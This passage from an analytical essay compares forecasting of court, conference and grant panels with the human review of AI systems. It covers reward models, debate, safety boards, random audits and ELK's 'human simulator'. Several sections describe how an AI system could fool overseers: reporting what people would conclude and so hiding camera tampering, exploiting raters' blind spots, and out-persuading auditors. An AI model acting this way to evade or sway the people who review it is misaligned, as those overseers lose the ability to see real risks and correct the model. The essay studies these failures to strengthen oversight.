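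How much a litigant can gain from the choice of judge depends on how much the judges differ. Knowing the judge's identity improved Zambrano's forecasts of French custody rulings by a few points but added little to Lera and colleagues' forecasts of US civil lawsuits. Avoiding an unfavourable judge may therefore matter a great deal in a few kinds of case and very little in most.

### Compliance, settlement and hopeless claims

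The same forecasts also help people who aren't trying to game a verdict. Stiglitz argues that people often break the law because they don't know what it requires, and that clear predictions could help them comply. If a company learns that a court would probably hold it liable for an unsafe product, it can make the product safer. This is improvement in Miller and colleagues' sense, because it changes the product the court would judge.

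Forecasts can also help the two sides of a dispute settle. Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000. If the plaintiff sees an 80% chance of winning and the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at only 40%, they won't find a settlement that both prefer to a trial. If both come to accept a forecast of 60%, any settlement between $45,000 and $75,000 is better for both than a trial. Stiglitz cites an experiment by Benjamin Chen and Anthony Niblett in which forecasts of legal outcomes brought people's expectations closer together. A forecast can also persuade someone to drop a hopeless claim before spending money on it, which leaves the court more time for difficult cases.

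But some claims that look hopeless change the law. Stiglitz's example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools. Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case, had doubted that a majority of the justices would overturn the earlier ruling that allowed segregation. A model trained on the Court's past decisions would probably have predicted a loss. Marshall's side went ahead anyway, so Stiglitz expects relying too heavily on forecasts would slow legal change but not stop it. Most of the change lost would be in less famous cases, in which courts adjust the law a little at a time.

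## What this means for human committees that oversee AI

People usually have to revise a paper or legal brief themselves to win approval, but an AI system under review may have written part of the file the committee reads, and its developers may have trained it to produce work that people approve of. Several of the main methods for keeping AI systems safe depend on people's verdicts, so it matters how well a model can predict those verdicts and what it learns by predicting them.

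### Where AI oversight depends on human verdicts

The most routine verdicts come from raters, people whom AI developers pay to compare responses. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each response a score, r, usually by this formula:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

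The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry model that Ding and colleagues used to rank research proposals, with each strength s written as exp(r), where r is the response's score. A response that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons between them. The developers then train the main model to produce responses with high scores. Raters normally judge alone, so they are not strictly a panel, but the reward model combines their choices much as a voting rule combines a panel's votes. Like PaperScorer, it predicts verdicts, but developers also use its predictions to change the work under review.

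In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. A judge who couldn't answer the question alone may still notice when one debater exposes a flaw in the other's argument. Courts rely on the same idea when they hear both sides.

Company boards review a model before its developer trains it further or releases it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that these boards eventually review safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they already are in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

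OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company currently decides whether to release a model. A model must pass one safety review before staff can use it and another before public release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's safety leaders, can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, according to an OpenAI update on its safety rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can accept or reject this advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Like the FDA's outside advisers, the group recommends but does not decide, so a forecaster could predict its advice correctly and still be wrong about whether the model is released.

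Outside evaluators and regulators could provide a further check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, proposes five principles for laws on the most capable models. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, government agencies or testers they license would have to examine each model. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined process for these decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

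Amodei also wants evaluators inside the companies with almost the same access as employees. OpenAI has begun a version of this with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the access is much narrower than OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

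This dispute is about what evidence reviewers receive. Even an expert panel can't judge evidence it doesn't have, and in most of these schemes the company under review decides much of what the reviewers see.

### Screening decisions for a human panel

People can't review everything that AI systems do. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI says it has strict controls during research partly because training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually. A simulated panel could check them all and send the doubtful ones to people. OpenAI already does something like this with its coding tool, Codex. Employees who use it generally have to run an automatic reviewer that sends risky-looking actions back to them.

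Suppose AI agents make 10,000 requests a day, of which a human committee would refuse 100. A simulated panel flags 90 of those 100 and 198 (2%) of the rest. The committee then reads 288 requests instead of 10,000 and refuses 90 of them, but the 10 that the panel missed go through. As with grants, accuracy is a poor measure here, because the simulated panel is right only 97.9% of the time, while always predicting "approve" would be right 99% of the time. The committee needs to know how many bad requests get through and how many requests it has to read.

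Setting the threshold for referral requires well-calibrated probabilities. If letting one bad request through does as much harm as 500 unnecessary readings, people should read every request with more than a 0.2% chance of refusal. The simulated panel must therefore distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance. Existing predictors of panels have not shown nearly this much precision. Even PaperScorer's corrected probabilities were off by two or three percentage points on average.

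Testing calibration at such low probabilities also takes a lot of reading. In the example, about 0.1% of the unflagged requests should have been refused. If the committee read 300 of them and found none that should have been refused, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. It would have to read about 3,000 without finding one to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 0.1%.

The simulated panel can be inaccurate on doubtful requests as long as it identifies them and refers them to people, and there aren't too many. If confident forecasts were as rare as they were for conference papers and civil lawsuits, a committee would still have to read most of its files. Routine actions by AI agents may be easier to sort because most are probably harmless.

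If there are too many doubtful files for people to read, the simulated panel will have to decide some of them. A reasonable minimum standard would be that it agrees with the human panel as often as a second human panel would. At NeurIPS, two human panels agreed on 77% of papers overall, and they would presumably agree less often on borderline ones. A safety board could measure its own agreement rate by occasionally giving the same file to two groups of reviewers.

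A simulated panel could also help people find inconsistencies in their own decisions. If it gives a file a 95% chance of approval and the committee refuses it, the members can check whether they applied a stricter standard than usual. The disagreement doesn't prove they made a mistake, because they may have noticed a danger that earlier files did not contain. There is probably little need to simulate the members' discussion, since doing so did not improve Kazinnik and Sinclair's forecasts of the Federal Reserve.

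### The human simulator

A simulated panel that perfectly predicted the human panel would also repeat its mistakes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, analyses this problem with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond by controlling a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the predicted video, and the system looks for actions whose video they would approve.

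Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it still in place, and people would approve that video. But to predict the video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering internally, so it already contains the information people need.

The obvious solution is to add a component, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter, that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones. The trouble is that two quite different reporters would pass this training:

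- The direct translator converts the system's internal picture of events into human terms and reports it.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and reports that.

Christiano and colleagues make the difference precise by assuming that both the AI and the people reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The direct translator translates any of the AI's variables that are relevant to the question, including those for events off camera. The human simulator uses only what people can observe and infers the rest as a person would.

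The two differ only where people are wrong. Suppose people label 1,000 training scenes and get 990 right, but miss well-hidden tampering in the other ten. Later, a more capable AI proposes 1,000 plans, of which 200 involve tampering that people can't see.

| Reporter | Training labels matched | Hidden tampering reported later |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 990 of 1,000 | 200 of 200 |
| Human simulator | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 of 200 |

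Training rewards a reporter for matching the labels, so it favours the human simulator. Removing the ten mistakes from the training data doesn't solve the problem, because both reporters would then match every label. Testing the reporters against people's verdicts on the later plans would make matters worse, since the human simulator would again get a perfect score. A forecaster of court rulings or conference decisions should be a human simulator, because its job is to predict the verdict even when the verdict is wrong, but an overseer that people rely on to notice what they missed should be a direct translator.

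A yes-or-no simulator reproduces only the mistakes that people usually make. If reviewers miss a certain kind of tampering 30% of the time, at random, the most likely label is still "tampered", and the two reporters will give the same answer. But if reviewers miss it 90% of the time, the simulator will answer "safe". Reward models have the same problem. If raters usually miss a particular kind of error, the reward model will learn to give high scores to answers that contain it, and the main model will learn to produce those answers.

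This argument establishes that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy scenes would become a direct translator, since the system already represents what is happening and translating may be the most natural way to answer. But they want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they count a method as a failure if they can describe a realistic situation in which it would go wrong, however unlikely.

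One reply is to install more cameras and have people examine the video more carefully. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but may not work against a sufficiently sophisticated system. They also consider relying on it dangerous, because the AI would still be searching for plans that look good, including plans that fool the extra cameras. They discuss better training data and penalties that would make training prefer the direct translator, but conclude that the versions they examined could still fail.

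Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from the center's 2022 contest for other ideas, describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. Two worlds could look identical on camera even though the diamond is safe in one and, in the other, someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both worlds, while the direct translator can give different ones, so rewarding different answers would count against the simulator. But a reporter could also earn the reward by varying its answers with some irrelevant hidden detail, so sensitivity alone doesn't make the answers true.

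*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a later work from the Alignment Research Center, aims to separate cases where the diamond will really stay in the vault from those where it will only appear to. Researchers would study how the system arrives at the prediction "the camera will show a diamond" in ordinary, safe cases, and an alarm would go off when the system reaches the same prediction in an unusual way. People would not need to understand the tampering, only to know that something was different. Harmless novelties could also set off the alarm, and people would then need to review them.

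### Persuading reviewers

Predicting a panel's verdict and persuading the panel are separate abilities. PaperScorer can estimate a paper's chances but can't improve them, and a good advocate may win over a panel without being able to predict its vote. The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

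In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned after about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

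| Human persuaders | Average change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The changes are measured against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The apparent benefit of coaching was small enough that it could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

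The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached elite debaters but was still as persuasive as they were. A safety board could reduce the AI's advantage by limiting the length of AI-written arguments and taking its time over them, but a short safety case may leave out evidence that the board needs.

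Persuasion can have a larger effect on a panel's verdict than on each member's view. Among people who opposed the policy at first, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Suppose five reviewers all start opposed, and each switches independently at these rates. A majority would switch 46% of the time with the AI and between 9% and 22% of the time with a human.

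Safety reviewers would probably be harder to persuade than the people in the experiments, who were members of the public discussing political questions with nobody arguing the other side. Reviewers are specialists who can consult colleagues and ask for more tests, and evidence can settle many of their questions. But expertise may not protect them completely. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems could influence "the judgments of the humans tasked with auditing them", but their experiments did not include auditors.

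Debate gives the judge a second advocate, which should make one-sided persuasion harder. Debate helps only if the true answer is easier to argue for than the false one. A fair debate also needs equally skilled debaters, such as two copies of the same model, because the AI judges in Suttle and Lillis's experiment tended to favour the stronger advocate. Even then, a debater trained to win will learn to exploit any mistake that judges regularly make, and the judge must rely on the opponent to point out the mistake.

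Forecasts become a means of persuading the panel when someone uses them to choose or revise what it sees. Training with a reward model does this automatically, because the main model generates many responses and learns to favour those with the highest predicted approval. As with the applicants who revised their flawed files, the approval rate will rise whether the main model fixes its mistakes or hides them.

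### What other panels can tell us about safety boards

Forecasts of court and conference decisions drew on hundreds or thousands of past verdicts. Safety boards have far fewer, and very few of those are refusals. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board committee that oversees OpenAI's safety decisions, said the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, according to testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the company's restructuring.

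If a board has reviewed 40 models and delayed two of them, always predicting "approve" would be right 95% of the time. A forecaster who predicted all 38 approvals and one of the delays would have a skill score of 0.5 because of a single case. The company's Safety Advisory Group also settles disagreements about whether to publish an incident, according to 日本時事新聞, but a record of those decisions wouldn't show how the group judges the safety of a new model.

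A board can also influence a model without rejecting it. Kolter testified that the committee had often asked for more information before its final review. Developers who know what the board expects can fix a problem or wait before they submit a model, much as drug companies seldom apply for approval after a failed trial. A long run of approvals could therefore mean the board is lenient or that developers take its standards seriously. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which. OpenAI publishes a model's safety results when it releases the model, so outsiders learn less about models it holds back.

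Records from other panels are unlikely to fill the gap. Both PaperScorer and the lawsuit model from Lera and colleagues became less accurate when the training data came from other sources or other states, even though the panels there did much the same job. A safety board does a different job, and the systems it reviews also change. OpenAI cites the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason it is hard to make safety cases for AI rigorous. A predictor that has learned which evidence satisfied the board in the past may therefore be of little help in identifying what should worry the board about newer systems.

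A general-purpose model might be able to predict a board's verdicts without a long record of past decisions. It could use the company's published safety rules and the case file to forecast a verdict as it would any other event. General models are now close to the best human forecasters on many questions, and early signals such as a board's request for more data would probably help here as they do elsewhere. The model could well predict most safety verdicts correctly, but so could anyone who always predicted approval. Its forecasts would be least reliable for new kinds of danger, where a mistake by the board could also do the most harm.

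A lack of past verdicts protects a board less from persuasion than from prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI changed the minds of people it had never encountered without needing a record of their earlier decisions, mainly by giving them a lot of information. An AI system might therefore be able to influence a safety board long before anyone could predict the board's verdicts well.

Researchers could test this with realistic safety cases, some containing deliberately added flaws. They would give each case to two groups of reviewers, and ask a model beforehand whether the reviewers would approve it and whether it was sound. Comparing the two groups' verdicts would show how consistent reviewers are, and comparing the model's predictions with those verdicts would show how predictable they are. The most informative cases would be those where both groups missed the flaw. If the model correctly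 predicted approval but also reported the flaw, it would be doing more than simulating the reviewers. If it predicted approval and called the case sound, it might be only simulating them, or it might have missed the flaw too. The test could cover only flaws that researchers already know how to create, so a model that passed it might still fail to report an unfamiliar danger.

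## Whether a panel can stay unpredictable without becoming arbitrary

A safety board would be harder to game if nobody could predict it, and some judges already think their own decisions are too easy to predict. In April 2026, Justice Sonia Sotomayor told law students in Alabama that a colleague had described a computer system with a very high success rate at predicting the Supreme Court's decisions. She had told him this was "a very bad thing" because it meant the Court was "way too predictable", according to *Barrett Says Supreme Court Avoiding AI Over Security Concerns* (Fischer, 2026). According to the Washington Examiner, her reason was that the justices might not be "opening our minds to new ideas enough".

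Sotomayor sees accurate forecasts as a sign of fixed thinking, while Chief Justice Roberts, according to Stiglitz, worries that judges may lack the courage to defy them. Models learn from past rulings, so judges who deferred to them would tend to keep the law as it was. Justice Barrett said in May that the Court does not use AI, for security reasons, so for now any pressure to defer would have to come from forecasts published outside the Court.

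Sotomayor's inference is only partly right, because a judge who applies a clear rule consistently is also predictable, even if she has an open mind. The worry is more justified if forecasters succeed by guessing which side each justice favours, and Stillwell and Harrington found that much of the models' accuracy on votes came from such guesses.

Philosophers of law have mostly treated predictability as a virtue, and Stiglitz cites three of them. H. L. A. Hart described rules as guides people use when deciding how to act, and Joseph Raz wrote that people should "be able to be guided by" the law. Lon Fuller invented a failed lawmaker called Rex, whose subjects complain that they need to know the rules before they act. Fuller argued that nobody can plan a life around "sporadic and patternless exercises of state power".

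These writers want people to know in advance what the law requires of them, which is different from knowing how a court will vote. A forecaster may correctly predict a 6–3 ruling from the justices' leanings when the law gives a citizen little guidance, and that forecast will fail once the membership changes. Even when the law is clear, the courts may be left with only the unclear cases. Stiglitz nevertheless uses his model's accuracy as a rough measure of how much guidance the law gives. Leaving out the ten criminal procedure cases would raise the model's accuracy on verdicts to 87%, and he considers unpredictability most harmful in that field because defendants can lose their liberty.

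Stiglitz concludes that a legal system needs some predictability, but not as much as possible, and that courts can adjust the level by changing what information they release. He discusses changing when courts name the judges in a case, leaving opinions unsigned, and not publishing dissents. Rulings without reasons would also deprive a model of data, but he does not recommend them because they fall outside the normal practice of courts.

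### Random verdicts and hidden judges

A panel can stay unpredictable by withholding only who will judge each file, or which of its claims someone will check. It still decides every file as it normally would, and applicants still know the standard they have to meet. Tossing a coin over each file would be a cruder way to become unpredictable. Identical files would then get different verdicts for no reason, which is the kind of power Fuller objected to.

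Even when judges' names are kept secret, two identical files can get different verdicts if they go to judges who disagree. Announcing the names early would not remove that inequality, because it comes from the judges' disagreement. An early announcement would only help applicants who can afford a good forecast and are free to act on it.

### A flawed file before an unknown panel

Suppose an applicant's file has a serious flaw, and half the members of a large pool would pass it anyway. If three members drawn at random vote independently and decide by majority, the file has a one-half chance of passing (3/8 for exactly two votes in favor, plus 1/8 for three).

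If the applicant learns the names before filing and can predict each member's vote, they will file only before a lenient majority and will always pass. If the names come out only after filing, half of such files will fail. Let G be the gain from approval and P the penalty for failing, including the cost of filing:

expected value of filing = ½G − ½P

When the odds are even, filing without knowing how the panel will rule pays only if the gain exceeds the penalty. With a gain of $100,000 and a penalty of $150,000, it loses $25,000 on average, so the applicant does better to fix the flaw or not file. An applicant who can predict the panel's verdict files only when it will be favorable, and so gains $100,000 at half of all opportunities and never pays the penalty.

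Without the penalty, secrecy achieves nothing here, because filing always has a positive expected value. If the applicant can also resubmit freely to a new panel, the chance of at least one approval in n attempts is 1 − (½)ⁿ, which is 75% after two attempts, 94% after four and 97% after five. Applying the penalty to every failure restores the protection. On average the applicant fails once before passing, so filing until approval is worth G − P, and it is again worthwhile only when the gain exceeds the penalty.

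Another remedy is to send a resubmission back to the panel that rejected it. If neither the file nor the members' views have changed, the chance of approval stays at 50% however often the applicant tries. Some courts do something similar for other reasons. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, sends cases returned by the Supreme Court to the same three judges. Clerks at the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, try to give a case to judges who have already dealt with it, according to the court's *FAQs*. The drawback is that an applicant who meets an unusually harsh panel the first time is stuck with it.

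### When courts name their judges

In the US federal appeals courts, the parties learn the judges' names only after the appeal is filed, so the names can't affect the decision to appeal, but they can affect whether the parties settle and how they argue. *Prepping for the Panel (Or Not)*, a guide by the law firm Carlton Fields, shows that the courts differ widely in how much notice they give.

| Notice before argument | Federal appeals courts |
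|---|---|
| About a month | D.C., Eighth |
| Two to three weeks | Third, Sixth, Eleventh |
| About a week | First, Second, Fifth, Ninth, Tenth |
| None | Fourth, Seventh, Federal |

The D.C. Circuit used to name the judges when it set the date for argument, before the parties wrote their briefs, according to *Random Assignment of Judges at the Court of Appeals*, a two-part post by the law professor J. Robert Brown on The Race to the Bottom. Harry Edwards, then the court's chief judge, explained in 1998 that this was mainly for the parties' convenience. He thought it could also lead to settlements, but said the judges did not know whether it had. Jordan (2007), in *Early Panel Announcement, Settlement and Adjudication*, found signs that the practice was working as intended, though the effect was "far from dramatic".

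That modest result suggests that litigants either couldn't predict much from the names or had other reasons to continue. Early notice could still help a company with many similar cases. The company could settle those assigned to unfavourable judges and argue the others, so that the court would set precedents in the company's favour.

Under its current handbook, the D.C. Circuit usually tells lawyers which judges will hear their case 30 days before argument, and never earlier. Stiglitz gives about two months, based on a 2011 guide, but the court has since shortened the notice. Final briefs are normally due at least 45 days before argument, so lawyers can prepare for a particular judge's questions, or settle, but they can't write the brief for that judge.

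The Fourth Circuit keeps the names of a panel's judges secret until the morning of argument, according to an archived version of its *Oral Argument Calendar*. The Seventh Circuit has the same policy. Judge Frank Easterbrook of that court wants lawyers to prepare "to face the circuit as a whole", but he acknowledged that many still try to aim arguments at individual judges when they arrive.

If a court names the judges only when it is too late to settle before the hearing, forecasts made in time for a settlement can't account for who the judges are. The effect is probably small in most areas of law, where knowing the judge adds little to a forecast.

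Secrecy can also favour insiders. Brown argues that it helps lawyers who appear often and large firms that can produce notes on any judge the same day. The Maryland Appellate Blog's *Reflecting on Secrecy in 4th Circuit Panel Composition* (2013) raises a similar concern about regular practitioners.

Brown's more serious objection concerns accountability. A judge may leave a panel because of illness or a conflict of interest, months after the court assigned the case. If outsiders never knew the original three names, they can't tell whether someone chose the new judge for his or her views. Brown does not allege that this happens now, but in earlier research he documented a clear example of biased assignment from the civil rights era. As a compromise, he proposes that courts name the panel before argument and list any changes since assignment. A court could also publish that list on the morning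 of argument, which would let outsiders check the changes without giving the parties more notice.

### Random assignment

Late disclosure does little good if litigants can influence who judges them. At the Fourth Circuit, a computer program assigns cases to panels without the judges' involvement, partly to prevent particular types of case from going to particular judges. At the D.C. Circuit, the clerk assigns judges to sitting days for a whole term and a program then schedules the cases, though judges may swap days if they become unavailable.

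The D.C. Circuit also refuses any outsider's brief that would force a member of the panel to step down. Outsiders with an interest in a case can ask to submit a brief, and a judge with ties to one of them might then have to withdraw. Without the rule, someone who disliked the panel drawn could remove a judge by finding an outsider with ties to that judge.

When a court assigns judges at random, a forecaster can use only the average of the pool of judges until the court announces the names. Random assignment reduces accountability only slightly, provided outsiders can verify the draw. Brown found that no court's method guaranteed neutrality, and that the Tenth Circuit came closest, with a program that recorded any changes to panel assignments.

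### Unsigned opinions and unpublished dissents

Late disclosure and random assignment can't make the Supreme Court less predictable, because the parties already know who will judge them. Neal Katyal, who argued against the administration's tariffs there, prepared with an AI model trained on 25 years of the Court's papers. Fischer reports that Katyal claimed the model predicted the justices' questions "almost verbatim".

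Stiglitz suggests that such courts could reveal less about each member. A model learns most from courts where every judge writes separately, as they did in Britain's House of Lords, and least from those that issue a single unsigned opinion. An unsigned opinion can still give full reasons, but the public can't see which judge is responsible for them, and judges may write or even decide differently when their names are not attached.

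Unsigned opinions would probably do little to reduce the accuracy of Stiglitz's own model, which learns from the justices' votes and the documents filed before each ruling, not their opinions. To hide the votes, a court would also have to stop publishing dissents. The Court of Justice of the European Union and France's highest administrative court publish none, and Germany's constitutional court published none until 1971. Supporters argue that this makes judges decide as an institution and may give their rulings more authority. But it also prevents outsiders from telling a unanimous ruling from a narrow one or examining an individual judge's record, and later courts lose the dissenters' arguments, which sometimes become law.

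A model can train on verdicts alone, so even hiding the votes would not prevent forecasts of the verdict. PaperScorer did this at ICLR without learning who had reviewed any paper. At the Supreme Court, the justices' questions would still be public, and without them Stiglitz's model did no better than always predicting "reverse". Holding arguments in private would hinder a forecaster more than unsigned opinions would, but it would end the public's best view of the Court at work.

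### France's ban on profiling judges

France took another approach in 2019 and restricted the use of judges' names. The law, as translated in ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*, forbids reusing judges' identities for "evaluating, analyzing or predicting their actual or supposed professional practices", with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The same reform made court decisions free to read online. According to McCann FitzGerald's *France Bans Analytics of Judges’ Decisions*, the ban was meant to stop litigants from shopping for a favourable court.

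Part of the background to the French ban was a machine-learning comparison of judges in asylum cases, which found large differences between them. Legal Futures' *French law banning naming of judges “will not stop analytics”* reports that judges asked for the ban after seeing information suggesting that some of them routinely rejected asylum claims. French lawyers then asked for the same protection. Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019) objects that the ban covers all analysis of individual judges, including traditional legal scholarship as well as statistics.

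The objection is strong, because the ban hides the differences between judges without reducing them. An asylum seeker's chances still depend on who hears the claim, but nobody may publish figures showing by how much. Lawyers who appear before the same judges every week can still learn their habits, an advantage that an applicant with a single case lacks. Researchers can study judges under pseudonyms, as Zambrano did, but parents in a custody dispute can't look up their own judge. Zambrano argues that better prediction could make judges' unstated reasoning more visible to families, in a field with about 100,000 disputes a year.

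### Lotteries for grants

A funder can use a partial lottery to make the verdict random for only some applications. Suppose 100 researchers apply for ten grants. Reviewers fund the four best proposals, reject the 80 weakest and draw the other six winners from the remaining 16. A forecaster who predicted the reviewers' sorting perfectly would still name only about six of the ten winners on average, because each proposal in the draw has a 37.5% chance of winning.

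A lottery among the 16 proposals deliberately treats like cases differently. The justification is that reviewers can't reliably separate these proposals, so a ranking would also be partly random. A lottery at least makes the randomness public and gives each proposal the same chance. But it weakens accountability, because losers get no reason beyond the draw and reviewers may avoid difficult judgments by putting too many proposals into it. Publishing the size of the draw and the rule for entering it would make such avoidance easier to notice.

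A lottery is a weak defence against gaming. An applicant who disguises a weak proposal well enough to enter the draw has a 37.5% chance of a grant, and one who does so in three rounds has about a 76% chance of winning at least once. Applicants also still have a reason to aim for the top group, because its members are certain of a grant.

Lotteries suit grants because the money is limited and no applicant is entitled to it. They don't suit criminal trials because defendants are entitled to a verdict on the evidence. A safety board has no fixed number of approvals to give out, so when it can't tell whether an AI system is safe, it can ask for more tests instead of drawing lots.

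### Unannounced audits

Panels accept many statements without checking them, such as an applicant's account of how an experiment went. Random audits can discourage false ones. Suppose a cheat gains G from a false statement and pays a penalty P if an audit exposes it. Cheating then fails to pay when

probability of an audit × penalty > gain from cheating

If a false statement gains $10,000 and the penalty for being caught is $200,000, any audit rate above 5% makes cheating unprofitable on average. If auditors miss half of the false statements they examine, the rate has to exceed 10%. If a cheat who is caught loses only what the false statement gained, even auditing every file would at most make cheating break even.

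Game theorists call this an inspection game. If the panel audited everyone, nobody would cheat and the audits would seem wasteful, but if it stopped, cheating would pay again. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. In equilibrium, the panel audits just often enough for cheating to break even, and applicants cheat just often enough for audits to be worth their cost:

audit rate = gain from cheating / penalty

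cheating rate = cost of an audit / value of catching a cheat

If an audit costs $1,000 and catching a cheat is worth $20,000 to the panel, 5% of applicants will cheat. A larger penalty would let the panel audit less often but wouldn't change the cheating rate, which is the cost of an audit divided by the value of catching a cheat.

The panel can do better by publicly committing to an audit rate slightly above the one the first formula gives, and keeping to it even when the audits find nothing. Cheating then has a lower expected payoff than honesty, so applicants who care only about expected payoff stop cheating. The panel needs to keep secret only which files it will draw. Data on past audits wouldn't help an applicant predict a properly random draw, and outsiders can check afterwards that the panel kept to its rate. Audits based on suspicion are also useful, but they can't replace random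 ones because a model could predict what makes auditors suspicious.

The main drawback is that honest applicants have to go through audits they did nothing to deserve. This burden can be heavy where the gains from cheating are large. If releasing an AI system early were worth $500 million to its developer and the largest possible fine were $1 billion, a regulator would have to audit more than half of all releases to deter cheating, even if its audits caught every false safety result.

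### Confidential criteria

Some panels keep their criteria secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to the criteria. This conflicts with the view, shared by Fuller, Hart and Raz, that law should be able to guide people's conduct, because honest applicants can't follow a rule they don't know. Outsiders also can't tell whether the panel applied its rule consistently or made one up afterwards.

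A panel's hidden preference may not stay secret, and uncovering it may not take many verdicts. Suppose the preference raises the pass rate from 50% to 70% for files with a certain feature. Comparing about 95 verdicts on files with the feature and 95 on files without it would usually reveal the difference. A consultancy that handles hundreds of applications would find the preference and could sell that knowledge, while a first-time applicant would have no way to discover it.

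Panels can avoid most arbitrariness by publishing the standard and keeping only the particular test secret. Schools do this when they tell students the syllabus but not the exam questions. A safety board could announce that it will test whether an AI system helps with cyberattacks, but keep the test cases secret. It would need new cases each time, because applicants would learn the old ones. Similarly, the D.C. Circuit's handbook explains how one judge screens each day's cases and allots time for argument, but the court doesn't reveal which judge does it.

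### Predicting the average member

Even when the members of a panel are hidden, a model can still predict how the pool as a whole would respond to a file. The table shows how much protection a hidden panel of three randomly drawn members gives when different shares of the pool would pass a flawed file.

| Share of pool that would pass the file | Chance that the panel approves | Filing pays if the gain exceeds |
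|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 3.6 times the penalty |
| 50% | 50% | the penalty |
| 70% | 78% | 0.28 times the penalty |
| 90% | 97% | 0.03 times the penalty |

Hiding the panel members' names works well when most members would catch the flaw, because the applicant can no longer wait for one of the few panels that would miss it. It does almost nothing when nearly everyone would miss the flaw, because an applicant who has used forecasts to revise a file until 90% of the pool would pass it doesn't need to know who is on the panel. The objection is therefore correct about weaknesses that members share, which are also the ones a model trained on many people's verdicts learns best.

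Larger panels don't solve this, because their verdicts follow the majority of the pool more closely, which also makes them easier to predict. With nine members instead of three, a file that 30% of the pool would pass gets through only 10% of the time, and one that 70% would pass gets through 90%.

Requiring unanimous approval catches more flaws than a majority vote, but it also rejects more sound files. If 90% of the pool would miss a flaw, a panel of three drawn at random would miss it 73% of the time under a unanimity rule and 97% of the time under majority rule. But if each member also wrongly and independently objects to 10% of sound files, the panel would reject 27% of those under unanimity and only 3% under majority rule. Recruiting members with different training would also help, because some of them might notice what the others miss. For flaws that no member would notice, a panel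 needs checks that don't depend on its members' impressions, such as repeating an applicant's experiment or tracking the outcomes of a random sample of approved files.
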